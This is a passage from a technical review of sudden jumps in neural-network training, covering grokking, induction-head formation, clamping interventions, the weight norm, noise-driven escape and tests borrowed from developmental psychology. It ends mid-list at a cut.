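A quantity can change before every jump, and even predict when the jump will happen, without contributing to it. Suppose a network has a weight that doesn't affect its output. Weight decay shrinks this weight by 0.1 percent at each update, so its size shows how long training has lasted. If similar runs all jump at about the same time, the weight's size predicts the jump well. But resetting the weight to its starting value would not delay the jump.

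To find out whether a quantity affects a jump, researchers can change it during training and see whether the jump moves. Many studies instead remove a component from a finished network and measure the damage. Barez and colleagues point out that removing an induction head this way shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation produced the ability. Testing that requires interfering with the formation itself, as Olsson and colleagues did with their smeared keys.

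### Features that form before the loss falls

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied early features by removing them from trained networks. They trained transformers in 18,544 runs on ten tasks, including binary addition and breadth-first search (visiting the points of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point). In six of the tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as the training budget grew, then dropped sharply. Single training runs had similar drops.

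Naidu and colleagues then looked for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition. For each position and layer, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the carry from the network's internal activity. At early positions in the sum, the probes could identify the carry before the loss began to fall, and did so better than probes on a network with random weights. They call features that appear this early *quiet features*.

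Binary addition shows why learning such a feature may not lower the loss. Each digit of the sum depends on two input digits and a carry, and it is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. This is a three-bit parity, so with random inputs the carry alone doesn't help predict the digit, and a network can learn the carry without lowering its loss on that digit.

Removing the carry from the internal activity lowered accuracy more than removing a random direction did. The difference was 41 percentage points for 16-bit addition, 50 for 32-bit and 75 for 64-bit. Removing another quiet feature, a digit of the first input number, had no effect at 16 bits, but lowered accuracy by 93 points at 32 bits and by only 6 at 64 bits.

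These networks had already mastered addition before the removal, with a loss below one billionth according to the 2025 version of the paper by Naidu and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that a trained network uses a feature that first appeared during the plateau. No run prevented the carry from forming, so without it the drop might have come later, by another route, or not at all. The probes also became worse at reading many quiet features after the drop, perhaps because the network had begun to represent them differently.

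The study rules out one of the alternative explanations that weaken the evidence from grokking. Each network saw each training example at most once, so the early features can't be a by-product of memorizing a training set.

### Clamping an induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened throughout training instead. They used a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no other processing between them. Its input is two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The correct output is that character's label. There are 50 characters and five labels, paired at random in each sequence, so the network has to get the answer from the sequence.

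Guessing among all five labels would give 20 percent accuracy. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which raised its accuracy to 50 percent, where it stayed until induction heads formed, much as they do in the early window of language-model training. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99 percent. The network also succeeded with new characters and with pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training.

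Removing any one second-layer head from the finished network lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point, yet the strongest head could reach 98 percent accuracy with all the others switched off. Because the heads were redundant, removing them one at a time revealed little about which ones mattered. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head switched on, each of the eight could learn the task, although the jump came later. They used the strongest head for their main experiments because a network with only that head still had a plateau and a jump.

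To test the induction circuit piece by piece, they split the previous-token head's work into attending to the previous token and copying its information forward. They split the induction head's work into reading its inputs from the right part of the internal activity, matching, and copying the label to the output.

Clamping supplies the correct result of some steps in a network's computation from the first update onward, while the network learns the remaining steps as usual. Singh and colleagues clamped activity rather than weights because a correct first layer taken from another network can be hard for later layers to use. Different networks store the same information in different directions. When the researchers froze the first layer at weights from a finished network, the second layer learned much faster if both layers came from the same random start.

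| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | All other steps | Similar jump |
| Whole first layer | Matching and label copying | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Entire matching operation, including the first layer | Label copying | Smooth exponential fall |
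| Label copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and label copying | Matching | Closer to an exponential fall |

Fixing only the attention to the previous token left the jump almost as it was. Researchers often use this attention pattern as a progress measure for induction heads, but here a perfect pattern from the start did not remove the wait. Its gradual growth therefore can't be the whole explanation of the plateau. (Fixing the pattern in all eight first-layer heads slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of those heads help with label copying.)

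Fixing the whole first layer made the jump much shorter but did not remove it, so the remaining steps must still contain parts that depend on one another. When Singh and colleagues fixed the entire matching operation, only label copying was left to learn. The loss fell along a smooth exponential curve from the start, so label copying behaves as a single part.

In the reverse clamp, which supplied label copying, the network still went through a short plateau and a jump as it learned matching, so at least two interacting parts remained. Supplying the first layer as well removed most of the jump. Singh and colleagues therefore identify three subcircuits: previous-token copying, matching and label copying. Earlier researchers had concentrated on how the head finds the right token, and often assumed that copying the label was easy.

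The product of three numbers discussed earlier behaves the same way. Fixing one factor at 1 shortens its wait from 99 time units to 4.6, and fixing two factors shortens it to 0.7 and removes the plateau.

None of the clamps left the first layer to learn alone, so the claim that the network would also learn previous-token copying smoothly is inferred from the other runs and the product model, not tested directly. The main results held for five different random starts.

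### More classes, more labels

If the three subcircuits are real parts of the learning process, changing the data to make one of them harder to learn should delay the jump by slowing only that subcircuit. Singh and colleagues separately increased the number of character classes and the number of labels, and each change delayed the jump in the full network.

They then used clamping to find the source of each delay. When they supplied the first layer and label copying, the network learned matching more slowly with more classes, but not with more labels. When they supplied the matching operation, it learned label copying much more slowly with more labels, but not with more classes. This makes sense because distinguishing more characters requires more precise matching, and reproducing more labels requires more precise copying.

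This supports the decomposition more strongly than the smooth curves alone, because each change affected one part but not the other. A coarser division would have hidden this difference, since both changes appeared to slow the second-layer head's learning when Singh and colleagues supplied only the first layer and let that head learn as a whole. They suggest that isolated parts, which learn much faster than the full network, could help predict its delays without long training runs, but they did not make a numerical forecast.

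*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that Wang and Murfet could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters by changing how much individual tokens counted in training. The timing evidently depends on the data, at least in small models.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examines whether a special burst of data triggers the jump. It estimates which training samples contributed most to induction heads and finds them spread evenly over training, although the induction score jumped. Influential samples from before or after the jump also worked when the experimenters moved them into the window where the heads form, and the heads continued to develop when they masked 95 percent of the samples in that window. The paper concludes that induction heads form by steady accumulation. The evidence counts against a special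 trigger in the data, but it doesn't show that the network's internal state changed at a steady rate, because a steady supply of useful samples could also drive accelerating growth.

### Smooth under a clamp, abrupt in the normal run

Each clamped run measures how fast one part learns when the others already work, which is never the case early in a normal run. The clamping results therefore do not show that the three parts grow smoothly during the plateau and that the jump comes when all three are ready.

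For comparison, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and supplied perfect matching only while measuring the loss, so the loss depended on how well the network had learned to copy labels. This is a progress measure of the same general kind as restricted loss. By this measure, the network learned label copying earlier than the rest, but the loss still had a jump. By contrast, when perfect matching was present during training, the loss fell along a smooth exponential.

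The difference is easy to calculate in the earlier model with two factors, a and b. At t = 2.3 in the normal run, setting b to 1 only for the measurement gives a loss of about 0.41, compared with 0.005 when b is held at 1 throughout training. The clamp during training let a learn quickly because a learns slowly only while b is small.

In the clamping experiments, the jump therefore comes from interaction between the parts rather than from a steadily rising hidden variable. As in the two-factor model, each part learns slowly while the others still perform poorly, so the jump is accelerating growth along one path.

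Clamping also changes the training problem. In normal training, the first layer's output and the original tokens are combined in the same internal activity, and the second layer has to separate them. The first-layer clamp supplies them separately, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge makes the task a bit easier. This may account for some of the reduction from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations. The finding that a jump remained is more secure, because it held even though the task was easier.

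A clamp can lead the network to a different solution. In another set of runs, Singh and colleagues fixed how one second-layer head divided its attention between the correct and wrong labels, and left the other heads free. With all the attention on the correct label, the loss fell exponentially. The loss fell more slowly as that share decreased, and the usual plateau and jump returned when the attention was split equally. With all the attention on the wrong label, the curve was smooth again. The network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one, unlike an ordinary induction head.

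Less targeted interventions are harder to interpret. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) takes 16 directions from an earlier training run and restricts a network of about 290,000 weights to updates along them. None of 12 runs grokked, but a comparison set of 16 directions also prevented grokking, because 16 directions are too few in any case. The partial restrictions, which only delayed grokking, are more informative.

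*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* describes a gentler intervention that mixes the representations of different examples at every training step. This delayed grokking by about 5,020 steps on average, with the total size of the weights held constant. The paper presents this as evidence that a fall in the entropy of the representations drives grokking. However, mixing examples also makes their answers harder to tell apart, which could slow learning regardless of entropy.

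Preventing a jump is also easier than producing one. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), suppressing the proposed precursor delayed or prevented grokking in all three task families. Boosting it had no effect in modular arithmetic and sped up grokking in a second family. In the third, mild boosting helped, but a single large push stopped the network from grokking within the training budget.

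### Nineteen quantities, of which three form the head

A simplified model explains the normal run in a way that clamping alone can't. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a similar labeling task with N pairs of items and labels. Their two-layer transformer has 114,688 weights if each item is a list of 64 numbers, but they proved that only 19 independent quantities can change during training, however large the network is.

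The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, as does rotating the labels or the position markers. The average gradient must therefore have the same symmetry, which restricts each block of weights to a simple form. Most blocks are zero or a multiple of the identity matrix, and some also include a multiple of a fixed matrix that links the positions of items and labels. All the weights start at zero, which already has this form, and every update preserves it.

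This requires weights that start at exactly zero, gradients averaged over all possible data, and perfectly symmetric data. The architecture keeps the outputs of different layers separate instead of adding them together as a standard transformer does. When Muşat and colleagues trained the simplified network with ordinary random batches, its final weights still had the predicted structure.

Three of the 19 quantities grew large, and they correspond closely to the three subcircuits of Singh and colleagues:

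- α makes each label attend to the item before it (previous-token copying).
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches (matching).
- γ sends the retrieved label to the output (label copying).

Muşat and colleagues then held the other 16 quantities at zero throughout training. The loss curve was very similar, though it dropped slightly earlier. This experiment removed everything except the proposed mechanism, whereas Singh and colleagues supplied some parts to see what the rest would do. The three remaining quantities are therefore sufficient for the jump in the simplified network.

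Muşat and colleagues proved that if only these three can change, and under further assumptions about the inputs, they always pass one half in the order γ, β, α. The time γ takes to do so grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². For long sequences, doubling the number of pairs should roughly quadruple the time until the complete head forms.

The order follows from what each part can learn before the others work. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the sequence, which contains a little of the correct label. Passing this average to the output slightly lowers the loss, so γ starts to grow at once. Untrained first-layer attention also retrieves a little of the right item for each label, which gives β a weak signal, of order 1/N². Once γ and β have grown, the signal for α is strong and α rises quickly. Label copying also came first in the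 ordinary runs of Singh and colleagues.

The plateau in this model therefore differs from the one in the product of three numbers, which starts near a saddle at the origin. Here the origin is not a resting point, because γ has a positive gradient there. The later plateau is long because the signal for β is weak. N stays fixed during a run, so the equations do not change, and the loss still drops because the state moves.

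### Holding the weight norm fixed

Grokking can be used to test whether a quantity that seemed to have a threshold really has one. The *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, rises while a network memorizes its training pairs and then falls under weight decay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 59. The norm at which the networks grokked stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training went from 30 to 65 percent. This narrow range might suggest that the norm has to fall to about 55 before the network can generalize.

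To test this, they rescaled all the weights after every update, starting after memorization, to hold the norm at a chosen value. They ran 16 networks at each value, all trained on 40 percent of the pairs.

| Held norm | Relative to the usual value | Median updates before grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so none of these values is a threshold. However, between 0.85 and 1.25 times the usual norm, each increase of 10 percentage points roughly doubled the time before grokking. The usual norm of about 55 is just the value weight decay has brought the network to by the time it groks.

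Two controls support this result. Rescaling to the usual norm at every update left the delay about the same as in free training, so the repeated rescaling itself did not slow the networks. Rescaling only once changed the delay by at most about 15 percent because the norm drifted back, which shows that a one-time intervention can make an important variable look irrelevant.

Holding the norm low sped up grokking no more than stronger weight decay would have. The long delays at high norms are more distinctive, because when the norm was free to change, no weight decay setting kept it that high until the network grokked. In a transformer without LayerNorm, the delay grew even more steeply with the norm. LayerNorm largely removed this dependence, because it makes the scale of many weights irrelevant to the output. In sparse parity, high norms had no more effect than weak weight decay does. The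 norm thus causes the delay in some networks but does not determine the timing of grokking in general.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, intervened on the content of the representations instead, adding a loss that made a transformer represent certain pairs of numbers alike while it learned addition modulo 97. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 runs grokked when the loss grouped pairs by their sum, 14 of 15 when it grouped them by their difference, and 0 of 20 when it grouped them at random. Grouping by difference is wrong for addition, but most of those runs still grokked because sums and differences need the same periodic features.

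Howe also copied the norms from the runs with the correct grouping, epoch by epoch, onto networks trained without the extra loss. None of these 15 networks grokked. The extra loss therefore did not help by changing the norm. The copied norms were two to three times the usual size, and they did harm by making the networks almost certain of their memorized answers.

The results support a weaker claim than Howe's conclusion that the grokking delay is the time needed to form the right structure. Supplying the correct grouping did not make grokking more reliable, since all ten ordinary runs also grokked. It cut the fastest grokking time from 5,500 epochs to 2,000, but the typical run became faster only at the strongest of three settings. The network could satisfy the random grouping only by memorizing it, so those runs show that competing demands can block grokking, but they don't measure how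 much of the normal delay comes from building features.

### Cause without a map of attractors

An intervention can establish that a part is necessary for a jump, sufficient for it, or responsible for some of its delay. Clamping supports these causal claims better than any recording of an undisturbed run could. But they are not claims about attractors, because a part can control the timing of a jump whether the network is leaving a saddle, moving slowly through a ghost or speeding up along a smooth path.

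Clamping the weight norm also changes the system being studied. In free training the norm is part of the state, but holding it at a chosen value makes it a control parameter. The clamped system may have fixed points that the free system lacks. A bifurcation in the clamped system would describe the free run only if the norm changed much more slowly than the rest of the state during free training.

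The norm experiments show no such bifurcation in the range tested. Every network held at 1.30 times the usual norm eventually grokked, but none did so within 20,000 updates. If training had stopped there, these networks would have seemed unable to grok, and a plot of success against norm would have had a sharp edge. The delay before grokking also grew more slowly at the highest norms, whereas it should grow without limit near a critical norm if a new attractor were about to trap the networks. Truong and colleagues can't rule out a true limit on grokking at still higher norms.

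Another experiment did find a sharp switch. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, took pairs of partly trained networks and gave one network the other's weight norm or weight *direction* (the relative sizes and signs of all the weights). In all 40 combinations, the frequencies in the final circuit resembled those of the network that supplied the direction. A single exchange of norms moved the grokking delay only about 30 percent of the way toward the other network's.

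Truong then shifted the direction gradually from the first network's to the second's before continuing training. The final circuit resembled the first network's over a range of mixtures, then switched to resembling the second's within a narrow range. Truong interprets this apparent critical value as a switch between two basins. The mixture sets only the starting point of the continued run and does not change the training rule, so if this interpretation is right, the experiment located, rather than a bifurcation, a boundary between two basins that both exist at every mixture.

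## Repeated runs: steady progress or a chance escape

Steady progress and a chance escape can produce the same curve in a single run, but they produce different spreads of jump times over many runs. A few runs should jump almost immediately if the jump is a chance escape, but none should if the network must first make steady progress.

### A million parity runs

Suppose a program looks for the three relevant bits of a 50-bit string by repeatedly guessing one of the 19,600 possible sets at random. The search is *memoryless*: the program learns nothing from failed guesses, so each new guess has the same chance of success. Half of all runs finish within about 13,600 guesses. More runs finish on the first guess than on any other, because fewer runs are still searching at each later guess. About 6.7 percent of runs finish within a tenth of the median time, and 0.7 percent within a hundredth.

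The average training time can't rule out this kind of search. Guessing sets takes on the order of nᵏ tries, and the training times that Barak and colleagues measured on small parity problems also grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. They therefore looked at the whole distribution of training times. In a million runs, some took far longer than the median, but none succeeded near the start. Within a tenth of the median time, a memoryless search would have had about 67,000 successes, and a search through the sets in shuffled order, without repeats, would have had about 50,000.

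The missing early successes do not rule out luck altogether. A run that needed ten lucky events in a row, each with its own memoryless wait of the same average length, would have less than a one in ten million chance of finishing within a tenth of the median time. Steady growth can also be mistaken for luck. Suppose x grows according to dx/dt = x and the jump comes when x reaches 1. If the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the waiting times have exactly the distribution of a memoryless search, even though nothing random happens after the start.

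Repeating the run from the same starting weights with different training examples avoids both problems. When Barak and colleagues did this, the loss curves from the same start stayed close together, while different starts gave very different waits. If the wait ended with a single chance event, runs from the same start would differ by about as much as their average wait. If it took ten such events in a row, they would still differ by about a third of the average. The growth equation for the disjoint-PolyNet gives the observed pattern, since with three blocks the wait is 1/w₀, where w₀ is the starting weight. However, the runs shown used batches of 128 examples, so the order of examples may matter more in noisier training.

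Wider networks provide another test. If each hidden unit were searching independently, a thousand times as many units should find the answer about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues trained networks with between one and three million hidden units on three-bit parities, with 1,000 runs at each width. But the time to success leveled off in large networks. Extra width mainly made very slow runs rarer, perhaps because a wide network is unlikely to have only bad starting units.

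I think these results together make it very unlikely that networks learn parity by a chance search. The repeated runs from the same starting point are better evidence than the gap at the start of the distribution, although the gap is the most striking result.

### When more noise means a longer wait

Another test is to vary the amount of noise. Noise helps a system cross a barrier, so more noise should shorten the wait before the jump. Smaller batches make the gradients noisier, and a larger step size makes each noisy gradient move the weights further.

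Sahasrabudhe (2026) found the opposite in *Marginals Before Conditionals*. Each input was a string with K possible answers, followed by a selector that picked one of them. A small transformer soon learned which K answers went with each string but ignored the selector, so its loss plateaued at ln K, or about 3 for K = 20. Thousands of steps later, it began to use the selector, and the loss fell to nearly zero.

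Raising the step size from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait before the jump from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the network never jumped. With batches of 32 examples, the network needed 742,000 examples, compared with 410,000 for batches of 128 or 256. With batches of 512 it needed 512,000, so larger batches did not always help. The curvature of the loss is also evidence against a barrier. On the plateau, at least one direction curved downhill, so the plateau was a saddle, not a minimum. That direction was several hundred times shallower than the steepest uphill one, and Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise makes it harder to follow.

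The same experiment allows a waiting-time test within a single run. If each string were solved by a separate chance event, about 29 percent should be solved by half the median waiting time. Sahasrabudhe checked 200 strings at half the time the loss took to drop and found none solved. Nearly all were solved soon after the drop, so solving them must depend on something they share. The network's output began to depend on the selector about halfway through the wait for the loss to drop.

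Most of these results come from a single random seed per setting. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22 and 71 percent of its mean, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A large step size can also slow training for reasons unrelated to noise. The evidence that the plateau has a downhill direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that noise holds the network there.

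### A network trapped on purpose

In other systems a chance escape is at least possible. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that grokking is such an escape and construct an example in which two attractors coexist. They trained three-layer linear networks on data containing two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8, and added a loss penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which acts as weight decay under ordinary gradient descent.

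For a single feature, let η be its strength in the data and λ the strength the network has learned. (These letters stood for the step size and the weight decay earlier.) If the three layers contribute equally, each has a weight w with w³ = λ, and the penalty is (3β/2)λ^(2/3). The full loss is

½(λ − η)² + (3β/2)λ^(2/3),

and gradient descent in continuous time gives

dw/dt = w²(η − w³) − βw.

The unlearned state λ = 0 is an attractor for every β above zero, as in the disjoint-PolyNet with weight decay. Unlike in that model, growth stops once the network has learned the feature.

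The other resting points satisfy β = w(η − w³). For η = 0.8, the right-hand side is largest at λ = 0.2, where it equals 0.351. For any smaller positive β there are two solutions. The smaller is a saddle, and the larger is the learned state, which is an attractor. They merge at β ≈ 0.351 in a saddle-node bifurcation, and for larger β only the unlearned state remains. The learned and unlearned states have equal loss at β ≈ 0.295.

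| β | λ at the saddle | λ in the learned state | Barrier out of the unlearned state | Loss of learned minus unlearned state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.00005 | 0.77 | 0.00002 | −0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.017 | 0.56 | 0.006 | −0.09 |
| 0.295 | 0.064 | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.093 | 0.34 | 0.028 | +0.02 |
| 0.351 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | +0.04 |

These values come from a consistent version of the model. The loss printed in the paper's main text is missing a factor of 3 needed to match the paper's condition for a resting point, and the saddle it gives at λ = 0.41 does not satisfy that condition. The paper also gives two values of β for its main experiment, 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in the figure caption.

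To set the trap, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network at β = 0.361, where the weaker feature has no learned state. They then lowered β and continued training. A network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. The trapped network did not learn the weaker feature for about 5,500 epochs, then learned it abruptly. A network that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, in two separate jumps.

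β stayed constant during each wait, and the unlearned state remained an attractor throughout. The bifurcation made it possible to prepare the trap, but on Ersoy and Wiesner's account the jump itself is a basin escape. A system can thus have a bifurcation without its jumps being bifurcations.

### Was it noise that freed the network?

The main evidence that noise causes the escape is how the wait depends on the step size. The average wait for an escape over a barrier of height ΔE is proportional to exp(ΔE/T), where T measures the noise. In training on random batches, T is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so the logarithm of the average wait should increase linearly with batch size divided by step size. Ersoy and Wiesner measured average waits over 50 seeds at each of five step sizes, and this linear relation fitted the results with R² = 0.991.

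This fit is less decisive than it looks, because the experiment kept the batch size at 64 and varied only the step size. Without noise, a tenth of the step size means ten times as many steps along the same path. At the five step sizes tested, the logarithm of this noise-free wait also lies close to a straight line on this plot, with R² = 0.91. Varying the batch size at a fixed step size would be a much cleaner test. So would measuring the spread of the waits, since escape over a single barrier should give nearly memoryless waiting times.

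The slope of the line is also hard to explain. It implies a barrier of 0.15, compared with 0.003 in their calculation and 0.028 in the table for β = 0.32. They attribute the difference to the network's 170 dimensions, but in the formula they use, the extra dimensions multiply the wait by a factor that doesn't depend on the noise. This moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

Which β they used also matters. At 0.32, the learned state has a higher loss than the unlearned one, and the barrier to falling back is only about 0.009, a third of the barrier to leaving the unlearned state. If noise could push a network out of the unlearned state, it should push it back even more easily. At 0.03, the learned state has a far lower loss, but there is almost no barrier to leaving the unlearned state.

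Another problem is that the noise from random batches shrinks as the three weights approach zero. On every training example, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three are exactly zero, their gradients are zero on every example, so random batches produce no noise in these weights. The network can leave only if training has left some small nonzero weights, and then the noise in them is small too.

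In the run that looks most like ordinary grokking, Ersoy and Wiesner used 25 training examples, with β = 0.0025. Training error fell to a plateau, test error stayed on a higher one, and after about 1,500 epochs the test error dropped sharply. The batch size was again 64, so unless the program drew examples with repeats, every batch contained the whole training set and there was no batch noise. The delay doesn't require batch noise, because in the one-feature model with η = 0.8, leftover weights of 0.01 are already outside the unlearned state's basin, whose edge is at w ≈ 0.003. With this run's step size of 0.1, these weights take about 1,500 steps to grow. This calculation assumes a convenient starting value, but it shows that lingering near a saddle could explain a delay of this length just as well as a chance escape could.

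The experiments do show that where training starts can change the wait several hundredfold. They don't yet show that noise ended it.

### Does ordinary grokking cross a barrier?

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer that grokked without batch noise. A barrier could still exist in principle, and an earlier theory describes grokking as a first-order phase transition, in which separate memorizing and generalizing states compete.

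Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier directly. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67 and estimated the volume of weight space corresponding to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this volume is an *entropy*. If networks with intermediate test accuracy were very rare, the entropy would dip between memorization and generalization, and a network moving at random would seldom cross between the two.

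Ordinary sampling would almost never reach the rare combinations. Their method therefore keeps a running estimate of the entropy and pushes the network away from combinations it has already visited, until it covers them all about equally. In the two tasks that showed grokking, x + y and x² + y, they found no dip in entropy between the memorizing and generalizing networks, and training loss didn't have to rise along the way. At a given low training loss, the most common kind of network had much better test accuracy than the network that training had reached.

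Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too fast solidifies before its molecules can settle into their most stable arrangement, and they then rearrange very slowly. On this view, the optimizer lowers the training loss so quickly that the network ends up in an unusual memorizing state, and grokking is the slow relaxation that follows. When they held the total size of the weights at a value that largely prevents grokking, training stayed close to the most common networks throughout, as the comparison predicts. They also built an optimizer that steers training toward high-entropy states. It reached good test accuracy in about 2,000 steps, similar to the standard optimizer, with almost no delay after memorization.

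The absence of a dip in the entropy is good evidence against one kind of barrier, but the measurement reduces hundreds of thousands of weights to two numbers, training loss and test accuracy. Two networks with the same training loss and nearly the same test accuracy may be far apart in weight space, with high loss everywhere between them. The entropy would look smooth even if a network could not get from one to the other. The comparison with glass doesn't rule out barriers either, because a real glass relaxes by crossing many small ones. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the memorizing network as stuck in a poor local minimum, which suggests that there is a barrier.

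Their result also contradicts Ersoy and Wiesner's model less directly than it seems to. In that model, the error on the data, ½(λ − η)², falls steadily from λ = 0 to λ = η, and the barrier comes entirely from the penalty on the weights. Zhang and colleagues measured training loss without a weight penalty and limited the weights with fixed bounds instead, so they could not have seen such a barrier.

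The effect of weight decay is a better way to compare the two accounts. In Ersoy and Wiesner's model, stronger weight decay should lengthen the wait, because a larger β raises the barrier out of the unlearned state (see the table). Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained networks on modular arithmetic at six levels of weight decay and found the reverse. The wait was proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so a tenfold reduction made it about 17 times as long. None of three runs without weight decay escaped the plateau.

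Yang concludes that the memorizing state is already unstable early in training and that weight decay eventually makes the network drift away from it. Steady drift along a set of equally good solutions would take time inversely proportional to the weight decay, an exponent not far from the measured one. The exponent alone doesn't prove this explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with a barrier that weight decay raises. For ordinary grokking, slow drift seems much more likely to me than a chance escape, although nobody has ruled out barriers in the full space of weights.

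### Two peaks across random seeds

Zhao and colleagues found that training runs of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, clustered into successes and failures, as in their addition experiments. Training these models repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies with random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. They then trained each copy further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

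When exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the guessing level of 25 percent. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored at or above the guessing level. The two groups were also visible in the loss, which is continuous. A test comparing the results with the closest single-peaked distribution rejected a single peak at p < 0.001. The distribution of the loss on ordinary text had only one peak.

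Final scores can form two peaks without two attractors if training stops before some runs have jumped. Suppose every run will eventually jump, the jumps begin at times spread evenly between steps 5,000 and 15,000, and each takes 500 steps. If training stops at step 10,000, half the runs have not begun to jump and 45 percent have finished. Only 5 percent have intermediate scores, so the scores have two peaks even though the jump times are evenly spread.

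Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, provide some evidence for this explanation. They used checkpoints of Pythia models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the jump came at very different training steps for different seeds. Some of the smaller models never jumped, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also jumped earlier on average. If larger models jump earlier and training always stops at the same step, a larger share of them will have jumped by then, even if no new attractor appears.

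The word "randomly" in the paper's title refers to differences between seeds, which may come from the starting weights rather than a chance escape. Ten seeds are too few to tell which, because even if the waits were memoryless, there would be a 50% chance that none of the ten runs succeeded within a tenth of the median time.

Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads lowered the final loss in smaller transformers trained on artificial tasks, and they propose that each head searches independently for the right attention pattern. The same idea failed for hidden units in parity. A lower final loss could have many other causes, so a test of the idea here would have to check whether doubling the number of heads roughly halves the wait before the jump.

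A deadline is a less convincing explanation for the results of the other language experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can swim will bark" becomes "will the dog that can swim bark?" The simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "can the dog that swim will bark?" On test sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. The networks that scored zero had thoroughly learned the wrong rule, so slow learning alone doesn't explain their failure.

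These networks probably settled into different solutions, but that could have happened without any run leaving the basin where it started. Each seed set both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the final scores can't show which of the two determined the rule a network learned. Training many copies from the same starting weights, each with the examples in a different order, would separate the two effects.

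## Varying a control parameter

A training curve shows one network while its weight decay, data fraction and other settings stay fixed, so a jump in the curve cannot establish a bifurcation. A *sweep* can provide stronger evidence. The experimenter trains many networks that differ in one setting, waits for them to settle and plots their final states against that setting. A break in the plot is a reason to suspect a bifurcation at that value.

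A sharp step in the plot does not prove that there is a bifurcation, though. In the disjoint-PolyNet with added weight decay, the step appeared only because the boundary between two basins moved past the runs' starting value. Psychologists faced a similar problem long before anyone studied grokking, and the tests they developed also apply to networks.

### Tests from child development

When someone pours liquid into a thinner glass, young children tend to say there is more of it, because the level is higher. Older children say the amount is the same. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that children pass between such stages discontinuously. Brainerd objected that nobody could test this claim, because a discontinuity looks the same as a continuous acceleration (recounted in Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004, *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*).

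Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, answered with criteria taken from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how resting points appear and vanish. In a later chapter, *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995), they use a model called the *cusp*. Written as a rule for motion, it is

dX/dt = b + aX − X³,

where X is the behavior and a and b are control parameters. When a is negative, there is one attractor for every b, and it moves smoothly as b changes. When a = 3, there are two attractors for every b between −2 and 2, with a repelling point between them. The last column below gives the time a small disturbance at the lower attractor takes to shrink to 37 percent of its size.

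| b | Lower attractor | Repelling point | Upper attractor | Recovery time at the lower attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | −0.81 | 1.99 | 0.86 |
| 1.99 | −1.06 | −0.94 | 2.00 | 2.8 |
| 2.1 | none | none | 2.01 | none |

Four tests follow from this picture:

- **Two-peaked outcomes.** For b between −2 and 2, some individuals settle at the lower attractor and others at the upper one.
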